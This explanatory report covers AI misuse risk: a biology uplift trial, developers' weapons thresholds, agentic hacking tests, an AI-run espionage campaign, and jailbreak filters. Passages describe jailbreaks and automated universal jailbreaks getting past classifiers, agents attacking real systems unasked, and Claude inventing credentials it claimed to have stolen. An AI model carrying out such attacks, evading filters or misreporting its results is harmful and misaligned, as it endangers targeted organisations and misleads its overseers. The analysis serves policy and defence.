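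Participants used a harmless virus in five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

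Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

#### Why four against five does not exclude a doubling

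Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 4% to 8%. We would then expect about three successes among the 76 people with the internet and about six among the 77 with AI. The trial found five and four, so two more successes in one group and two fewer in the other would be enough to hide the doubling. If someone ran the trial many times with these true rates, the AI group would have *fewer* successes than the other group about one time in ten.

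A few different outcomes could just as easily have moved the ratio in the other direction. If two more people with AI had succeeded, and one fewer without it, the result would have been 6 of 77 against 4 of 76. That is a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 0.79, and news coverage would presumably have been different.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates than they observed: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Forecasters in a companion survey expected 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

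So the main result is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised success to the 27% that forecasters expected, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, instead of the four who did. The result is weak evidence against a doubling, which is roughly the effect Anthropic reported from its own measurements in mid-2025.

#### The evidence from single tasks

More people completed individual tasks than the whole sequence, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates for the other tasks.

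After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). This analysis deserves less trust than one planned in advance, but it is still the best available estimate of hands-on uplift from AI models of that period, and it suggests that the uplift was modest.

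The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. An attacker with no deadline might turn such partial progress into success. But the AI group did worse at the last step in assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong materials or sequences and the novices could not recognize the errors.

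Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Holding a pipette is easier to learn from a video than from written instructions. People who used AI more did not do better in cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the models. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident in the models' help, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

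The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. But the trial may also have understated the danger. A real attacker could have more than eight weeks and might be far more motivated than a paid volunteer. The models are also old now, since participants spent most of their time using models such as Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived on the 28th day. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

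### The "cannot rule out" determination

From results like these, a developer can conclude that a model is below a threshold, that it is above it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Where the developer bears the burden of proof, inconclusive evidence leads to the same safeguards as a finding that the model is above the threshold. A developer may therefore apply those safeguards without having found that the model can turn a novice into an attacker.

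Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but unlike with every earlier model, it could not rule this out.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same with GPT-5 a month later.

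A year later, Anthropic was firmer about known weapons but still not certain. In the summary of its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, it judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the main text, it more hesitantly writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as past it, and that the test results support the view that this one may be. The safeguards are the same in either case, and Anthropic says that once they are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

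Anthropic reached a different conclusion on novel weapons, determining "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. According to thezvi, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. In the card for that model, Anthropic describes subtle but pervasive failures of judgement, such as exaggerating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

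| Model | Date | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the threshold of the time | Not the reason for the safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High, as a precaution | Not rated Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic treated it as past CB-1 | Below CB-2, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Same biology safeguards in kind for the public version | Below CB-2 |

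Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published between these releases on 14 August, covers all of the company's models together. It rates the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but stresses substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, according to a news report republished by the trading platform Webull. These ratings take safeguards into account, so a model could be past CB-1 and still be rated low risk. They also depend on how well the safeguards work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of misuse.

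The report also partly addresses the baseline problem by covering both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the marginal risk, meaning the risk they add given that other developers' models exist. thezvi approves of this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The uncertainty about whether models can give meaningful help now extends from novices to experts. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It wrote that "we cannot make that same assurance" for today's models, according to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic*. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models are past CB-2.

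### Whether the tests can settle anything

Critics say that developers' tests neither prove nor exclude the danger, and Anthropic has largely conceded this for known weapons. When it rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Longer studies might help, but by the time their results come in, developers have released stronger models. The laboratory trial, for example, ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it the following February.

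thezvi is blunter about the newer threshold. He calls the assessments "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but wants to know what result would have put it above. He also doubts that the method would reveal in advance the point at which someone learns to work around the models' weaknesses. If each model is only modestly better than the last, none of them may look like the one that crossed.

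The news site gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement tend to favour the conclusion that a threshold has not been crossed, a structural bias that arises because it is very hard to prove that a model can replace a leading specialist. It suggests adding intermediate warning levels so that weaker evidence would count towards caution. The criticism applies much more to CB-2, which covers novel weapons, than to CB-1, which covers known ones. Anthropic treats CB-1 as crossed when it is uncertain, but it has concluded that its models fall short of CB-2, while admitting that it might be wrong.

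There is also less new evidence about novices than one might expect from the number of system cards. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 determination from outside, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic training. Its assessment therefore concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up experts. That is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it means that the evidence on how much a novice gains, which is the question behind most companies' thresholds, still comes mainly from 2025 models.

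The case for precaution starts from the fact that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does more harm than restricting a harmless one. Needless restriction means some researchers lose time and some customers go elsewhere, but a dangerous release may kill people, and the developer cannot take back advice the model has already given. In the 2025 forecasting survey, experts' estimates implied at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year once AI matched a team of virologists at troubleshooting. A developer who thought there was only a one in ten chance that its model added that much risk would still be accepting about 120 expected deaths a year by doing nothing. On those figures, the developer could justify a filter that removed most of the danger without proof, or even a probability above one half, that the model was dangerous.

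The drawback of this argument is that developers may be unable to rule out meaningful help to attackers from almost any capable model. A rule that every new model meets no longer identifies which ones need safeguards. This has more or less happened among the leading developers for known weapons. The laboratory trial is some evidence that they acted early, since their mid-2025 models gave novices modest practical help at most. But it doesn't justify removing the safeguards from the models of late 2026, which nobody has tested in the same way.

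Anthropic has in practice extended the precaution to the upper threshold. Although it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, it restricted access to dual-use research biology as it had for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division, in which the public version has strong biology safeguards and biomedical researchers who need the other version can apply for access.

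## Agents that act instead of advising, and cyber attacks

The novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did all the work themselves and could make a mistake each time they acted on a model's advice. An AI agent removes most of these opportunities for error because it does the work for the user, who never has to learn how.

A model can help an attacker in three ways:

- Advice: the model explains how to do something, and the person does it.
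- Execution: the person directs the work, and the model carries out the steps.
- Acting on a bare goal: the person says what they want, and the model works out the steps and carries them out.

Suppose someone with no training wants to steal a company's customer records. If an AI only gives advice, they have to understand the instructions, type the commands and interpret the results. If an agent executes the steps, they still have to know what to ask for next and recognize when a result looks wrong. If the agent can act on a goal alone, they have to give it little more than the company's name.

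The argument that tacit knowledge protects us is weaker for agents that do the work themselves, because they don't have to teach the user any skill. The user's skill then matters mainly for catching the agent's mistakes. Studies of AI advice may therefore understate how much agents add. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

The change appears first in cyber attacks because the whole attack can happen in software. An agent can write a program, run it, see within seconds whether it worked, and try again at almost no cost. It doesn't need a dangerous strain, a controlled chemical or manual skill. An attacker can also run many copies of the agent against different companies at once.

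### What OpenAI's two cyber levels measure

OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cyber address different dangers. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI expects a model at this level to make attacks by non-state actors more likely and more frequent, because it would help novices create known biological and chemical weapons. In cyber, it expects more attacks of the kinds that already happen, because a model that does the skilled work removes a bottleneck for both experts and beginners.

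As an invented example, suppose a gang has five members who each work 2,000 hours a year, and each attempted break-in takes 100 hours of skilled work. The gang can attempt 100 break-ins a year. If an agent does 90% of the work, each attempt takes only 10 hours of the members' time, so they can attempt 1,000 a year without learning anything. Even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed, total damage could rise tenfold, and a study that measured uplift per attempt could find none.

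The definition does not mention novices, but it still covers them, because a user needs to know very little if a model automates an attack from start to finish.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that models might help human hackers enormously before they automate anything. The lowest cyber tier in OpenAI's legal document does include models that give "material technical assistance" to active operations using known methods. The High level could also cover such models, since it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks and does not exclude others. But a developer that looked mainly for automation could overlook a model that made every gang member three times as productive.

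The Critical level adds novelty and independence. Once a software maker knows about a flaw, it can publish a fix, called a patch. A flaw that only the attacker knows about has no patch, which is why security specialists call it a zero-day. OpenAI considers attacks that use new flaws or new methods the most serious kind, because they are unpredictable and scarce. A model that could find such flaws in many well-protected systems would end that scarcity.

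A model also reaches the Critical level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. OpenAI worries that "unilateral actors" could then cause a catastrophe. One person might be able to do this without a gang, whereas the clearest danger at the High level is that existing gangs do more of what they already do. OpenAI first said in August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

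### Tests of hacking agents

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on one such exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI linked its models' recent gains in hacking to their ability to work alone for longer.

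Such exercises test skills separately, while a real attack combines dozens of steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

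A small gain in reliability at each step greatly raises the chance of finishing an attack this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish the attack about three times in ten, because 0.963^32 is about 0.3. At 98.4% per step, it would finish about six times in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a capable agent can recover from an error, so this is only a rough guide. But it helps explain how models can go from never finishing a range to finishing it often within months.

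| Range | What it simulates | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | As above | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | As above | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
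| Zero Energy | A hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. The results on the two older ranges are also weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies, because those ranges had no defenders, the model started with access to the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

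AISI also estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The first rate is almost a threefold increase per year, and the second almost sixfold.

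Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute put Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from there to eight hours would take almost two years. But by May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a very small sample, and the institute had timed human experts on only some of them. It also limited how much text each model could process, so its results understate what the models can do. In May, it could not say whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

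The Zero Energy result of December 2026 makes a one-off jump less likely, though it doesn't give a doubling time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones. The models had to take control of the network's research section. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

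Twelve successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence about this network, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would succeed 12 times in a row less than one time in 20. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. At $168 each, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts, so money could replace a good deal of skilled labour.

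It is harder to say how a real company would have fared. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder. The testers had also switched off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

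The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve them. It tested what an agent can do when given only a goal, and did not measure how much the agent would help a human attacker compared with other tools. In the most dangerous case, a user with no skill, the agent's ability and the help it gives are nearly the same, because such a user has almost no chance of succeeding without it.

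*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports a test on current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of easy tasks and 30% of medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model did no better on easy tasks than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may be imprecise. But the newer model still failed most medium tasks, which makes it look less formidable than Zero Energy does.

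Developers cannot easily avoid producing these abilities, because making an agent better at programming is likely to make it better at hacking too. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these abilities increasingly emerge from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without specific training.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The operators misled the model about the purpose of the work.

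Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw and exploring the system behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval. Claude was carrying out directed tasks more than pursuing a goal without further instructions, although it made many small decisions on its own.

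Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming it had obtained credentials that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is good evidence that an agent could do the practical work of an attack on real organisations, even with 2025 models. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, though time spent checking false results would reduce that number. That fits OpenAI's reason for a threshold about scale.

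The campaign is much weaker evidence about unskilled attackers, because skilled people built the system that coordinated the agents. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets they would have breached without Claude. Anthropic is the main source for this account, and the 80 to 90% figure is its own estimate.

The operators were linked to a state, and even a well-staffed group like theirs apparently found it worthwhile to save labour by using a commercial product. The theory that a government with its own experts gains little from a model therefore looks weaker in cyber than in weapons work. Safeguards on public models can hinder some states as well as non-state actors.

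Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources may now be able to carry out attacks like this. It noted that the group behind this one had relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools. Anthropic's conclusion was a forecast in November 2025, and the best way to check it is to look at what criminals have done.

### Criminals and lone attackers

Criminals were using agents before GTG-1002. In August 2025, Anthropic described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. The ransomware seller resembles the novice in the weapons thresholds more closely than a state team does.

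Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated, partly because anyone can download similar software. In one case from the report, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they collected more than 2,100 sets of access credentials from over 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

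Some of the attackers had no organisation behind them. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a lone hacktivist who targeted European political parties, and an operation run partly by Chinese undergraduates that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some of these may not be real, since models sometimes report flaws that do not exist.

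According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This claim is the most direct support for its forecast, but it rests on investigators' judgement rather than a comparison with attackers who lacked AI. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be assumed to be typical. However, none of the attacks used its most capable models.

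In a broader sample, most attackers still used AI to prepare attacks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. But the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

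That rating combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible damage, but does not estimate whether an attack would succeed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their finding that an attacker's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score is more relevant to the thresholds. Skill accounted for about 8% of the variation, so among the people Anthropic caught, expertise was a poor guide to how dangerous their use of AI was.

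In October and November 2026, AI-assisted attacks disrupted the European Commission, the British welfare and pensions department and a Canadian system for export permits. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada did not name the attackers and said that many of the weaknesses they used were already well known. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) adds that the Commission's attackers reportedly used a free, open-source hacking agent, which Microsoft had also seen used by groups linked to China and North Korea. A criminal could download the same program, so its use does not identify the attacker.

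These attacks took services offline for days or weeks, but their reported harm falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The evidence of criminal use is now strong, but the evidence that such use leads to catastrophe still comes mostly from simulations.

In each of these cases, a person wanted the attack. In several tests during 2026, however, agents attacked real systems or acted against real people although nobody had asked them to. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that this happened in one of AISI's own tests. The same hacking skill makes both dangers worse, but the protections differ. A developer can try to stop a malicious user by checking customers and blocking their requests. Neither measure helps when the customer is honest and the request is harmless, or when the agent is still inside the developer's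 laboratory. In those cases, the developer has to confine the agent, monitor it and train it to stay within its task.

### Whether defenders keep up

Defenders have an advantage in cyber that they lack in biology. A software company can use an agent to search its own code for flaws before release, with full access to the code and no need to hide. When the company fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the patch is protected. After GTG-1002, Anthropic similarly argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude to go through the data from the attack.

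But patching is slow. An organisation has to find out which of its machines are affected, test the patch and often interrupt a service to install it. Canada warned that public websites might go offline for this reason. Some old equipment gets no patches at all. For a flaw that has just become public, a simple formula gives the period of danger:

Days exposed = days until the organisation installs the patch − days until attackers can use the flaw

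In a hypothetical case, an organisation takes 30 days and attackers take 10, so it is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. If AI also halves the organisation's time, the exposure falls to 14 days, less than the original 20. AI could save the attackers at most 10 days, but it could save the organisation up to 30.

Organisations may not achieve such gains, because much of the delay comes from staffing, approvals and fear of breaking something. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital with one technician probably could not. Zero-days are worse, because the danger begins before anyone can write a patch.

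Agents may also make detection less effective. Anthropic describes a group linked to Russian intelligence whose agents reworked its malicious software whenever security products began to recognise it. In the past, attackers had to spend time and money responding to each new detection. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", attackers with agents may be able to adapt faster than defenders can produce new detections.

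Defenders may well have the advantage in the long run, because the most widely used programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and agents can help find and fix them. The next few years look more dangerous, because attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders have to change millions of machines. This is a reason to let defenders use the strongest models first, as the companies' cyber access programmes try to do. But their head start may be short. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in cyber in 2025 and have since narrowed the gap.

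### Agents in biology laboratories

An agent can already do the part of biology that happens on a computer. Homeland Security News Wire lists these tasks as reading the literature, designing molecules, planning experiments, interpreting results and coordinating the work. According to the publication, the risk is that each task becomes easier and cheaper for malicious people too.

The rest of the work is physical. Somebody has to obtain and handle the material, cells take days to grow however fast the agent is, and an ambiguous result can waste weeks. Automated laboratories could remove some of this difficulty. If a robot handles the liquids, manual skill no longer matters, and the remaining task is to write correct instructions for the robot, which is closer to what models do well. OpenAI accounts for this possibility in its Critical level for biology. The company's legal document gives the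 example of a system that designs a weapon, acquires the materials, and produces and deploys it.

This is a future danger, since there is still no public evidence that an agent has done this. A robot would also repeat an agent's mistakes, including wrong recommendations like those models made in the 2025 trial. An attacker would need access to expensive machines or to a company willing to run the experiments, whose staff could refuse, whereas a hacker can rent a computer without anyone's permission.

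Agents thus raise the risk of cyber attacks sooner, but a biological attack could kill far more people. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that misuse of models a developer can withdraw is relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and people will notice it before anything large happens. The record of cyber attacks partly supports this. Developers and governments had more than a year of smaller AI-assisted attacks to learn from before an agent broke into Zero Energy. The first successful release of a contagious pathogen could be a catastrophe, so a developer cannot count on a similar warning before it needs safeguards.

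## Filtering misuse and vetting users

If the first serious attack could come without warning, a developer has to stop dangerous requests as they arrive. Every known safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this defence in depth.

### One request through the layers

Suppose a science graduate who wants to hurt people asks a public chatbot how to make a known biological weapon. The developer has trained the model to decline such requests, and it usually does when people ask openly. The training is less effective when people lie, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did.

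The graduate then tries a jailbreak, which works on the model. But a separate classifier, which the developer has trained only to recognise dangerous exchanges, can still block the answer. It checks the request and then the answer as the model writes it, because some requests look harmless until the answer begins. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026, a blocked request goes to a weaker model, and the user gets a notice.

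A classifier is much less reliable when a request resembles ordinary science, like the orthopoxvirus grant application that Anthropic's filters allowed. The graduate might likewise ask only for small, ordinary-looking pieces of the work. Developers try to catch this by reviewing accounts and conversations afterwards. Because no user is waiting for a reply, developers can use slower, more powerful classifiers and look at everything an account has asked. Anthropic included such a review in its 2025 safeguards plan. However, the model may already have given the graduate advice by then, and banning the account can't undo that.

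Reviewing conversations later also requires storing them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. In September 2026, it loosened this rule for Fable 5.1, letting eligible customers use the model with no retention until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Until then, Anthropic can review much less of what those customers do.

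The remaining layer is the response to new jailbreaks. Banning a user who finds a jailbreak doesn't stop others from copying it, and it may work for them too, so the developer has to block it for all users. Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which work on most dangerous questions in a field. These are the most worrying kind because making a weapon requires answers to many questions.

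The response to a jailbreak can be more disruptive than the jailbreak itself. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June, three days after the release, by putting export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

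Anthropic says several weaker models, including those of competitors, could find the same flaws. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and the shutdown was out of proportion to the danger. At the time, companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it.

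One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Rating jailbreaks by what they would add today is sensible for deciding which to fix first, but it has the drawback of any moving baseline.

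### Test results for the classifiers

Anthropic's main filters are called Constitutional Classifiers, after the written rules, or constitution, that define which content is harmful and which is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that the company uses these rules to generate large numbers of artificial examples and trains the classifiers on them. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and retrain the classifiers.

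VentureBeat reports that about 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours attacking the first version for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but this prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a more usable version on artificial attacks and found it about as robust. VentureBeat's headline figure is that the method blocks 95% of jailbreaks. The more usable version refused 0.38% more requests and needed about 23% more computing.

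Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams earned $55,000 between them. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. The main change is that it judges each answer together with the request that led to it. A first check needs very little computing because it reuses signals the main model already produces, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. The table compares an updated version of the old design with three stages of the new one. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about CBRN weapons.

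| System | Serious jailbreaks per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused | Added computing, with the old design as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer judged together | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same, with a cheaper first stage | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computing. If the old design added 23% to the cost of running a model, the final system would add less than 1%, leaving companies much less financial reason to drop their filters.

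Most of the fall in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%, but by their own measurements the old design had already come down to 0.073%.

The evidence for greater robustness is also thin. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreaks. At the old design's rate, they would have found between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, but would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

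Some attackers are more capable than bounty hunters. Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak in the version with a first stage that needs less computing power, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks. It believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, which human testers had attacked for more than 3,700 hours with only one complete success. The attack also worked on an OpenAI filter. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore good evidence that a filter resists casual attackers, but much weaker evidence that it resists a skilled team with computing power.

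Other government tests have had similar results. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that, for some kinds of request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better protected one. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined. British and American testers also found a universal jailbreak in one of Anthropic's systems, which led Anthropic to rework its safeguards. The company had given them direct access to the classifiers' scores, a large advantage over ordinary attackers.

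For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak, but that AISI made progress towards one in a short first test. The company says it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and block them before anyone uses them widely.

Even a successful jailbreak can make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice would find it hard to tell which answers had become wrong. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

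### Ten dangerous requests among ten million

Even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless requests than dangerous ones, because dangerous requests are so rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. Its filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it blocks about 9.5 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 blocked requests is dangerous.

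The table compares this filter with three alternatives.

| Policy | Dangerous requests stopped, out of 10 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The filter described above | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| A stricter filter that catches 99% and wrongly blocks 1% | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| A narrower filter that catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 |
| The original filter, with vetted users exempt | 9.5 | 2,000 |

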